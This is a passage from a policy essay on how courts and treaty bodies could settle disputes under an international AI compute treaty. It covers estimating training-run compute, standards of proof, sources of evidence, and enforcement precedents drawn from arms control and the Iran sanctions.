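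The arbitrators can award Wingtech money if the Netherlands treated it unlawfully, but none of these proceedings will decide who should get Nexperia's chips. The carmakers that ran short of parts have no standing in the case because they were customers, not investors.

### When a state obeys a compute treaty and an investor sues

Investment tribunals could also hear claims over AI itself. Eftekhar (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Disputes in Investment Treaty Arbitrations*, expects these claims to become more common because foreign companies are investing heavily while governments write new rules. Data centres made up more than a fifth of the world's spending on new foreign investment projects in 2025. A company might also count as an investor if it runs a city's transport system with AI, or if it needs a local licence or local servers to sell subscriptions.

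Eftekhar describes two likely claims. A company that built a data centre when a country had no AI law could argue that strict new rules defeated the expectations it relied on when it invested. A company that had to reveal its source code could argue that the government had expropriated its intellectual property by destroying its value.

Both arguments could be used against a compute treaty. Suppose a company from Singapore owns a data centre in Brazil with 5,000 advanced chips, and the treaty's council orders Brazil to surrender them. Brazil obeys, and the company sues Brazil for the chips' value. If Singapore had also joined the compute treaty, Brazil could argue that both governments had agreed to such orders. If Singapore had not joined, Brazil might have to choose between breaking the compute treaty and paying the company.

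Drafters could prevent some investor claims by stating in the treaty that measures it requires do not breach investment agreements between its parties. They could also create a fund to compensate owners who had followed the rules. A company that invested after the treaty took effect would have a weaker claim in any case, because it could hardly argue that the limits were unexpected.

Investment treaties offer much less to a company that wants chips and cannot get them, because they protect an investor against the country in which it has invested. A Kenyan hospital that the United States refuses to supply has no investment in the United States, so it has no claim under such a treaty.

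### Who could have challenged the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

The US order of June 2026 raised the question of access to finished models, and it lasted less than three weeks. The letter containing the order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

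The most likely legal basis for the directive is a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one that covered all foreigners worldwide.

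On 26 June, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release. Foreign users took no part in these talks, although the order had been aimed at them.

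A foreign government would have struggled to find a tribunal. The WTO is the obvious candidate, but a model that people use over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has no clear equivalent of the GATT's ban on export restrictions. The agreement mainly protects foreign companies that sell services in a country, not foreigners who want to buy services from that country. Japan might have argued that the order put a Japanese software company at a disadvantage against its American rivals, if the company served American customers with a product built on Fable 5. The United States could have answered that Anthropic had cut off the American rivals too.

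If a panel had accepted such a claim, the American security defence would have been weaker than it is for chips. The agreement on services has almost the same security exception as the GATT, but there was no emergency in relations between the United States and Japan, and most subscribers were not supplying an army. The order also applied to a Canadian engineer living in California but not to an American criminal living there, which makes it harder to see how it protected anyone from misuse.

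Only foreign investors in the United States, such as a fund that owned shares in Anthropic, could have brought a claim before an investment tribunal. Many American investment treaties let the government decide for itself what its security requires, and an 18-day suspension would rarely destroy the value of a shareholding.

The International Court of Justice is a less obvious route. Several older American treaties of friendship and commerce, including one with Japan from 1953, still send disputes to it. The 1953 treaty promises Japanese people and companies the same treatment as Americans when they do business in the United States. Japan could have argued that the order broke this promise to Japanese engineers and firms there, though not to users in Tokyo. The treaty has an exception for "necessary" security measures, but it doesn't say that the government decides what is necessary. In the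 Nicaragua case, the court held that similar wording left the decision to the judges.

Any of these cases would have taken years, but the order lasted only 18 days. If a compute treaty promised access to models, requiring governments to give notice and reasons before cutting users off would help those users more than a right to sue afterwards. A government could still act at once in an emergency, but it would have to explain its decision to a neutral panel within a few days or restore access.

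## How could a tribunal establish what a training run did?

If one state accuses another of training a model above the limit, the judges have to reconstruct what thousands of chips did, perhaps months earlier, whereas a panel reviewing a refusal to sell chips can at least read the decision. The judges need the total number of operations used in training, and they may have to settle for an estimate.

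### An estimate on both sides of the limit

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors find 2,000 H100 chips in an undeclared building. The draft treaty published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists the top speed of one H100 as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Staff admit the chips trained one model, but the logs are missing. Delivery notes and electricity bills suggest the training took between 20 and 30 days. Chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data or for other chips, so the inspectors estimate that these ran at 20 to 40 per cent of their top speed.

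| | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed of 2,000 chips | 1.98 × 10¹⁸ operations a second | 1.98 × 10¹⁸ operations a second |
| Share of top speed | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Duration | 20 days, or 1.73 million seconds | 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds |
| Total | About 0.7 × 10²⁴ | About 2.1 × 10²⁴ |

The run was either well within the limit or about double it. Better evidence about the dates might be enough to decide which. If the run lasted the full 30 days, it broke the limit narrowly, with 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations, even if the chips averaged only 20 per cent of top speed. If it lasted 20 days, it broke the limit only if the chips averaged more than 29 per cent of top speed.

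The most useful record would be the training log, in which the software notes each step and how much text the model has processed. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (the fragments of words it trained on) and then by six. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ operations and this model has 70 billion parameters. If the log shows 2 trillion tokens, the total is 8.4 × 10²³ and the run was legal. If it shows 2.4 trillion, the total is just over 10²⁴ and the run broke the limit. The tribunal could determine the number of parameters from the finished model, but not the number of tokens.

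A government could also forge the log. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a check in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector then repeats the training between two copies and sees whether the result matches the later one. Ansari rates this check as still needing research, and it can't be done if the developer has deleted the copies.

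### Who has to prove it, and how convincingly

Without the log, the result depends on who has the burden of proof and how sure the judges must be. International courts normally expect a state that alleges a fact to prove it, but they are less consistent about the standard of proof. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence because the charge was grave. In many other disputes, judges and arbitrators accept whichever account is more likely.

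If the judges treat every combination of speed and duration in the inspectors' ranges as equally likely, about 81 per cent of the combinations exceed the limit. That can be enough to prove a breach under one standard of proof but not under a stricter one.

| Rule of proof | Likely result without a log |
|---|---|
| The accuser must show that a breach is more likely than not | The accuser wins |
| The accuser must leave no reasonable doubt | The accused wins |
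| The accused must show that a breach is unlikely | The accuser wins |

The figure of 81 per cent depends on an assumption about how fast the chips ran. If an expert persuaded the judges that poor cabling had held the chips to 22 per cent of their top speed, the run would have needed almost 27 days to exceed the limit. About a third of the possible durations are at least that long, so the accused would win under all three rules.

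The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem with their 150-kiloton cap on nuclear tests. American officials had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from distant shock waves, and could be wrong by a factor of about two. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused Moscow of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the administration's method of measuring the explosions overestimated their size. The two governments had agreed beforehand that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations.

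A compute treaty could include a similar margin, so that a tribunal would find a breach only when the lowest credible estimate is above the limit. On its own, the margin would reward a government for destroying records, because the less the inspectors know, the lower their lowest estimate will be. The treaty would therefore also need to punish the loss of records.

The accuser should probably also bring claims that are easier to prove, such as failure to report the run. Even the lowest estimate is 68 times the 10²² FLOP reporting threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the chips were refining an existing model, a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies, and every estimate is well above it. The draft also presumes that unauthorised training above its limits was aimed at creating superintelligence, so the accuser would not have to prove a motive.

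Breaches of a limit on computing speed would be easier still to prove. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware, four of which cap total training compute, at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of those four also ban clusters above a certain speed, 10¹⁹ operations a second in one and 10²⁰ in the other, and require a licence for much slower ones. Under both proposals, the 2,000 chips would be legal but would need a licence. A tribunal could establish this by counting the chips and reading the manufacturer's data sheet.

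### What counts towards the total?

Even when a log is complete and accurate, the parties can dispute which operations count. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. This can add about a third to the number of operations without changing the finished model, and the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token leaves it out. In the case of the log that showed a legal 8.4 × 10²³ operations, the chips could therefore have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

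Scher and colleagues define FLOP by "the number of mathematical operations done", which suggests that repeated calculations count. The accused government could reply that the limit is meant to measure how capable a model might become, and that repeating a calculation does not make the model more capable. The wording favours the accuser, but the point is arguable enough that the treaty should address it.

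The number format could also decide the case. An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the 2,000 chips used 8-bit numbers, they performed between 1.4 and 4.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a range entirely above the limit. Both drafts would count all of these operations. If a treaty counted each 8-bit operation as half an operation, the estimates would again fall on both sides of the limit.

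If a laboratory fine-tunes a model after training it, a tribunal may have to decide whether the two stages count as one training run. Suppose the laboratory trains a new model with 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP and fine-tunes it with another 8 × 10²². Each stage is within its own limit, but together they come to 1.03 × 10²⁴. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", so the accuser could argue that both stages are one run. But the draft also calls post-training "a training run", which makes it a separate run. The accused would probably win, even if it had planned both stages from the start.

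The definition also covers large searches in which a developer trains many versions of a model to find the best settings. If 50 versions used 3 × 10²² FLOP each, the search used 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The wording suggests that the whole search counts as one run, although no single model came close to the limit.

Some work that makes a model more capable may not count as training under the draft's definition. Ansari reports that a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. The longer computation is not training under the definition, because the model's parameters stay the same. It is less clear whether the small model's training includes the operations the larger model used to produce that output.

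Judges can resolve such questions, but laboratories need the answers before they start a run. Drafters could add an annex of worked examples and require a running total of compute for each model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built on. A running total would remove disputes over whether to count runs separately, but it could eventually leave nobody allowed to improve a popular model.

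### Where the evidence could come from

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts verification methods into those that rely on the chip, on equipment around it, and on people. A treaty could use some of these methods much sooner than others. The table draws mainly on Ansari's ratings, and on Koopmanschap and Barten for satellites.

| Evidence | What it could show about the 2,000 chips | Readiness |
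|---|---|---|
| Declaration of a planned run | The developer's own estimate and code | Usable now, but only as honest as the developer |
| Chip register | How many chips there should be, and where | Needs engineering work but no new research |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips, their wiring and any surviving logs | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Who used the chips and for how many hours | Usable now, but not for chips a government owns |
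| Power data | When the site was busy, and perhaps when it was training | Usable now for rough checks |
| Satellite images | Probably nothing, because the site is too small | Usable now for large sites |
| Counters on the chip | The total number of operations | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to become widespread |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Dates, deleted files and who gave the orders | Usable now |

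The site in the example would draw about two megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Larger sites need cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which stand out on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. The estimate rests on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

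Sales records may be more useful than pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research group, that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings. A serial number found in the abandoned building could therefore lead to an owner, whose contracts might show when the chips arrived.

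Power data could narrow down when a training run took place. Training alternates between heavy calculation and a pause while the chips exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect that rhythm. When the operator made no attempt to hide it, the method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

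A tribunal should not rely on a single alarm. In 25 days there are 7,200 five-minute periods, and a data centre that never trained anything would set off false alarms in about 72 of them. A real training run would set off thousands of alarms in a row, and the first and last would show how long it lasted. But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data, and their method does not count operations and can also be triggered by other work with a similar rhythm. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell workloads apart by power use against a determined government. The new results make that look less certain, but nobody should base an accusation on them until someone has tested the method on a real data centre.

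A counter on the chip would give judges the best evidence of what a training run did. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. A secure version would take years. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about chips already under supervision, which they think engineers could refit within one to two years of developing the technology. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on inspectors and paper records at first.

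Staff may remember facts about a training run that can no longer be recovered from the machines. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and these have a long history in other agreements. The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would cancel secrecy contracts that stop employees from reporting violations, and would offer them and their families asylum. An engineer might not know the total number of operations but could remember that the run took a full month, which would put even the lowest estimate over the limit. The judges would still have to consider whether the engineer had seen this first-hand and whether they had a grudge against the laboratory.

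### When a state withholds the evidence

The accused state will usually control the building, the staff and the records. The International Court of Justice dealt with this problem in its first contested case, *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters near Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court refused to assume that Albania knew about them just because they were in its waters.

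But the court also recognised that a state's control of its own territory can make it impossible for anyone else to get direct proof. It therefore let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the conclusion left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts the court sent there reported that lookouts on the coast should have noticed anyone laying mines. In April 1949 the court held that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

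By the same reasoning, a tribunal could find that a government knew about a data centre if soldiers guarded it and a state company supplied its power. This reasoning would be less useful for counting operations, because guards and power lines suggest that someone was training a model, but not whether the run used 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁴.

Britain also withheld its naval orders when the court asked for them, citing secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion against it from the refusal. The court was similarly cautious in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Serbia supplied minutes of its defence council with passages blacked out, and the court declined Bosnia's request to demand the full text.

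Trade tribunals have gone further, at least in principle. In a dispute over subsidies for regional jets, Canada refused to give a WTO panel details of how it had financed a sale. In 1999 the Appellate Body held that governments have a duty to answer such requests and that a panel may draw an adverse inference from a refusal, concluding that the missing information would have hurt the side withholding it. But it let stand the panel's decision not to draw one, because Brazil had not made a strong enough case for it. The WTO's subsidies agreement is firmer about one information-gathering procedure, in which panels "should draw adverse inferences" if a government doesn't cooperate.

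A compute treaty could go further and require laboratories to keep their logs for several years and store a sealed copy abroad. If the logs disappeared, the tribunal would assume the highest credible estimate, which in the example is about 2.1 × 10²⁴, unless the state could show otherwise. The state should have that chance because disk failures and fires can destroy logs by accident, although a state that had kept the sealed copy abroad would probably still have the records.

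Accusers may be tempted to get the evidence themselves. Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the Corfu channel without Albania's permission, partly to collect the mines as evidence. The court ruled that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty, but it still considered what the navy had found. A tribunal that did the same with files a rival had stolen from a data centre would encourage more hacking, and it would also have to check whether the thief had altered them.

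### Keeping secrets from the other side

A government may have honest reasons for withholding a log. Its laboratory's code and training data could be worth billions to a competitor, and a military model might reveal the army's plans. The draft by Scher and colleagues bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away from the site of a monitored run. If a tribunal worked under the same rule, its experts would have to examine the records on site.

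The judges do not need to see most of these secrets. They could have two or three neutral experts read the log at the site and report only the total, the method and the margin of error. In the WTO dispute over subsidies to Airbus, special rules let only approved people read the most sensitive business figures, and only at secure locations. Ansari also describes protected areas inside a chip that could in theory prove that a run had stayed within a limit without revealing the model. A large run would need these to work across many chips at once, which they could not yet do as of April 2026.

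Intelligence is harder to share than business data. A satellite picture reveals how much detail the camera can capture. From an intercepted message, the other side can learn which channel to stop using, and quoting a remark that only three people heard could get the source arrested. An intelligence agency may also have received the information from an ally that forbids it to pass it on. A government might therefore rather lose a case than explain how it got its information.

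The judges should not accept a summary of secret evidence without checking it. In February 2003, the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented intercepts and satellite pictures to the Security Council as proof that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles. An accused state that cannot see the evidence cannot correct mistakes in it, for example by showing that a building in a satellite picture is a cold store.

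Some countries let security-cleared lawyers challenge secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that this is fair only if the person knows enough about the accusation to give the lawyer useful instructions. In a dispute over a training run, the accused government would need to know at least which building and which dates the claim was about, and in many cases that alone could expose the source.

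It would usually be better to use intelligence to decide where to look and let inspectors collect evidence that everyone can examine. The judges could then base their ruling on the chips and logs without learning who supplied the intelligence. If the government empties the building before the inspectors arrive, the tribunal might have only the intelligence, and it should be reluctant to find a breach on that alone.

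### Judges, engineers or both?

Drafters could leave the facts to judges, who would hear experts chosen by each side. The International Court of Justice did this when Australia argued that Japan's whaling programme was not really scientific. Lawyers for each country questioned the other's experts, and Japan's expert conceded that its scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose the number of whales to kill. The court ruled against Japan in 2014. Public questioning can expose a weak argument, and the losing side at least knows that it had a proper hearing.

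If governments choose their own experts, each will pick one who supports it. One expert would testify that the 2,000 chips ran at 22 per cent of their top speed and the other that they ran at 38 per cent, and judges without technical training might have no good way to choose between them. In a 2010 case about pollution from a pulp mill in Uruguay, two judges criticised the court for weighing complicated scientific evidence without appointing its own experts. Neutral experts would help, but they would lengthen the case and still depend on whatever records the accused state provided.

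A treaty could also let a technical body establish the facts and require the judges to accept them. The Indus Waters Treaty, which India and Pakistan signed in 1960, lets a neutral expert decide certain engineering questions about dams, and the decision binds both governments and any later court of arbitration. In 2007 a neutral expert largely approved India's Baglihar dam but required changes to the design. Under a compute treaty, the technical body's inspectors would already know the data centres and could protect secrets better than a court.

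Someone has to decide which questions are technical and which are legal. India and Pakistan disagreed over whether a dispute about two dams belonged before a neutral expert or a court, and in 2022 the World Bank started both procedures. Under a compute treaty, a finding that a run used 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations might depend on whether repeated calculations count, which is a legal question. Judges who had to accept the engineers' total would also be accepting their reading of the treaty.

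The technical body could also decide the whole case alone. This would be the fastest option, which matters while a run is still under way, because the same engineers could read the meters, order a pause and announce a violation within a day. However, they would be judging their own inspections, and an official who had wrongly approved a run would have a reason to blame the laboratory. They might also have little independence, since the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues could stop a finding against either country.

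Under the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency shares information about a declared run only if it concludes that the run broke the treaty. A state that suspected the agency of wrongly clearing a rival would therefore have no data with which to challenge the decision.

Binding technical findings seem the best of the three options, provided that the judges still decide the legal questions. The technical body could order an immediate pause and report a separate range, rather than a single total, for each disputed counting rule. In the example, it might find 0.8 to 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations without the repeated calculations and 1.1 to 1.2 × 10²⁴ with them. The judges would accept both ranges unless the engineers had ignored evidence or had a conflict of interest. They would then decide the case by ruling on whether repeated calculations count.

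## What happens when a state is found to have cheated?

Even after a state is found to have trained a model above the limit, someone still has to stop it from going further or penalize it for the violation. Arms control treaties mostly leave this to governments and give courts little or no role. Four cases since 1983 show what governments did when they suspected cheating, and how much the outcome depended on who could block a decision.

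### A radar in Siberia

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build new early-warning radars only along the edges of their territory, facing outwards. They worried that a radar further inland could help guide a banned missile defence. In 1983, US satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, about 750 kilometres from the nearest border and facing across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet land.

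The United States complained to the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments had set up to handle such questions. Delegations from each side met in private, and the commission could decide nothing unless both agreed. It had settled several complaints in the 1970s. This time the Soviet delegation said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans did not believe this, and there was no third party to resolve the disagreement.

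The argument lasted six years. The Soviets let a group of US congressmen visit the unfinished radar in September 1987 and stopped work on it soon afterwards. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range nuclear weapons until the Soviets dealt with the radar. In September 1989 they promised to dismantle it, and in October their foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

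The United States could wait because the radar was impossible to hide, took years to build and was useless until it was finished. But a training run might end before the two delegations first met, and the laboratory could then copy the finished model onto a portable hard drive. The bargaining would be easier to repeat, because members of a compute treaty could withhold something the accused state wanted, such as chips, until it let inspectors in.

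### Syria loses its vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Investigators working for the United Nations and the convention's own organisation later found that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons again. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have extended the investigators' mandate.

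Other governments then turned to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs the convention and where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who was behind an attack. In April 2020 the staff reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah three years earlier. The organisation's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, but it did not do so. On 21 April 2021 the conference of all the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office, a penalty no member had received before.

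Suspending some of Syria's rights under the Chemical Weapons Convention made little practical difference. Syria still had all its duties under the treaty, and its government kept denying the accusations until rebels overthrew it in December 2024. But the treaty's members obtained an official finding against Syria, which Russia had been able to prevent at the UN Security Council.

Losing its voting rights would be a heavier penalty for a state under a compute treaty if that state sat on the council that approves inspections. But in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto their own suspension.

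### Iran before the nuclear agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also has a 35-government board without vetoes. Its inspectors had found traces of uranium at places in Iran where the government had declared no nuclear work. The board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 urging Iran to cooperate, and on 12 June 2025 it formally found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. MyJoyOnline reported that 19 members voted in favour, 11 abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

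The IAEA board's resolution *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) rests on Iran's failure to cooperate, which included giving explanations that inspectors did not find credible and "sanitizing" suspected sites. The board also found that inspectors could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Similarly, if a laboratory had wiped its logs, a tribunal could find a breach without knowing how large the training run had been.

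The board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, a step that would have required a second resolution. Iran responded to the first resolution by announcing a new enrichment site, DW reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

The IAEA board passed the second resolution 15 months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. By then a new war, which began in February, had damaged nuclear sites again (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

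Before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It no longer knows how much has survived, but believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the UN Security Council once before, in 2006. The Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused. The Council is unlikely to do so again because Russia and China can veto any penalty there, even though they could not stop the board from finding a breach.

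### Sanctions that return unless the Council objects

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 Iran nuclear deal foresaw that veto and found a way round it. The deal suspended the UN's sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. A government with a complaint was supposed to take it first to a joint commission, then to foreign ministers or a three-member advisory board that gave a non-binding opinion. These steps could take about five weeks. If they failed, the government could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", which started a 30-day countdown.

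At the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions would return unless the Council had voted to keep them suspended. Diplomats call this snapback. A permanent member friendly to Iran could normally veto new sanctions, but under this rule any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to keep them suspended.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on whether to continue the sanctions relief, with four of its 15 members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A second attempt on 26 September failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so no veto was needed to block either attempt. The sanctions returned on 27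 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. They argue that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Russia adds that the European governments lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves (United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*). In their view, the sanctions ended permanently on 18 October 2025, when the Security Council's resolution on the deal expired.

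The deal gave no court the power to settle this argument, and the Council did not ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. The Court had said in 1971 that a party that does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. It would have had to decide whether the alleged European breaches were real and serious enough for that principle to apply.

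Because of this disagreement, the Council committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and cannot work. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China also vetoed a US proposal to extend the mandate of the experts who would report violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but in practice each government now decides whether to apply them.

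A compute treaty could make penalties take effect automatically after a deadline. For example, chip deliveries to an accused state could stop 30 days after a complaint unless the treaty's council voted to continue them. This would keep a friendly government from protecting the accused with a veto, but it would also let a rival cut off deliveries on weak evidence. A tribunal should therefore have to rule within those 30 days on whether the complaint was valid and whether the complaining state had the right to make it.

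### How quickly can a court step in?

The International Court of Justice held in 2001 that its interim orders are binding, but the time it takes to issue them varies widely.

| Case | Application | Interim order | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States, over a German on death row in Arizona | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | Arizona executed him the same day |
| Ukraine v. Russia, over the invasion | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Russia continued the war |
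| Nicaragua v. United States | 9 April 1984 | 10 May 1984 | 31 | The United States went on supporting the contras |
| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | Myanmar failed to preserve evidence |

The hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s in the earlier example could finish an illegal run in about 12 days. Of these four orders, only the one in the German case would have come before the run finished. The judges issued that order so quickly by skipping the hearing, because the execution was hours away.

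The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea has about a month under its rules to hear and decide whether a state must release a detained ship. A compute treaty could set a shorter deadline by keeping one judge on call who could order a pause in training within hours, with a full hearing a few days later. If the accused state turned out to be innocent, it would have lost less than a week of training. The accuser could post a bond to cover that loss, which would discourage it from using complaints to slow down a competitor.

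However, none of the defendants in the table stopped. An order to pause a training run would work best if inspectors were already on site and could see whether the chips had stopped running.

### Do states obey judgments?

In a 2004 book on the court's decisions, the legal scholar Constanze Schulte found that states generally complied with final judgments but were less reliable about interim orders. Aloysius Llamzon concluded in 2007 that almost all of the court's recent judgments had led to substantial, if imperfect, compliance. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams put the rate lower in a 2004 study, at roughly two-thirds. The results differ partly because researchers disagree about how to count a state that obeys a ruling late or only in part.

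Libya is a good example of a government that obeyed a ruling even though it lost territory. On 3 February 1994 the International Court of Justice awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a stretch of desert over which the two countries had fought a war. Libya had a much stronger army than Chad and had troops in the strip, but it withdrew them by the end of May, and UN observers confirmed the withdrawal.

These figures probably overstate how well states would comply with rulings about AI. Many of the court's cases concern borders, and both governments have often agreed to go to court because they want the dispute settled. A state that secretly trained a model for its army would be more like Russia in 2022 or the United States in 1986, which each thought the matter too important to leave to judges. Compliance would also be harder to check than it was when observers watched Libya withdraw from Aouzou,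 because nobody can be sure that a laboratory has deleted every copy of a model.

If a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the winning state can go to the Security Council. Article 94 of the UN Charter lets the Council recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment, but does not require it to. The Council has never ordered any measures under that article. When Nicaragua asked it in October 1986 to call for compliance with the court's judgment, 11 members voted in favour, three abstained and the United States vetoed the resolution. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Article 94. Lawyers also disagree about whether a state can go to the Council over an interim order, because Article 94 obliges members to comply with the court's "decision" but its paragraph on going to the Council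 refers only to a "judgment".

A compute treaty therefore should not rely on the Security Council to enforce rulings against the Council's permanent members. The states in the treaty would need penalties they could apply themselves.

### What could the other members do?

The available remedies differ mainly in who has to carry them out. The offender can easily obstruct a penalty that needs its help, and the other members may never impose one that is expensive for them.

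| Remedy | Who must act | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|
| More monitoring | The technical body's inspectors, with the accused state's permission | Staff and equipment |
| Limits on chips, or a shutdown | Engineers at the site, or the council by remote control | Lost computing for the site's customers, including foreign ones |
| Surrender of chips | The accused state, and another state that stores or destroys them | Transport and guards, plus any compensation to private owners |
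| Loss of chip supply | The few governments whose companies make chips and chipmaking machines | Lost sales, and the risk of retaliation |
| Exclusion from markets | Every importing member, through its own customs and courts | Dearer goods and lost trade |

More monitoring is the cheapest remedy and suits a state that broke the rules through carelessness. Inspectors could stay at the site permanently, as the US nuclear regulator's inspectors do at American nuclear power plants. Scher and colleagues would require continuous monitoring of every declared cluster, even without a violation, so the penalty under their plan would have to be something more, such as re-running a larger share of the work or giving foreign inspectors more physical access.

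The draft also lets the technical body slow chips down without turning them off. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If engineers replace the fast cables between chips with slow ones, a hospital can keep using an existing model, but a laboratory can no longer train a new one. This seems a good response to a first serious breach, because it removes the danger without punishing people who depend on the data centre.

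A full shutdown would be more certain. Scher and colleagues would require a state to power off its chips whenever inspectors could no longer tell what the chips were doing, even before anyone had proved a breach. Eventually the council might disable chips remotely through a mechanism built into the hardware. It would then not need the accused state's help, but hackers or a hostile government might use the same mechanism against hospitals and banks. Scher and colleagues think current technology is too insecure for remote monitoring, so for now a shutdown would need people on site.

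Taking the chips away altogether requires the offender's cooperation, unless another state is prepared to use force. Libya cooperated in 2004, letting American aircraft carry off parts of its nuclear programme in return for better relations. Iraq handed over weapons to UN inspectors for destruction in the 1990s, but only after it had lost a war. Parties to a compute treaty could offer the offender something in exchange for its chips, such as an end to sanctions.

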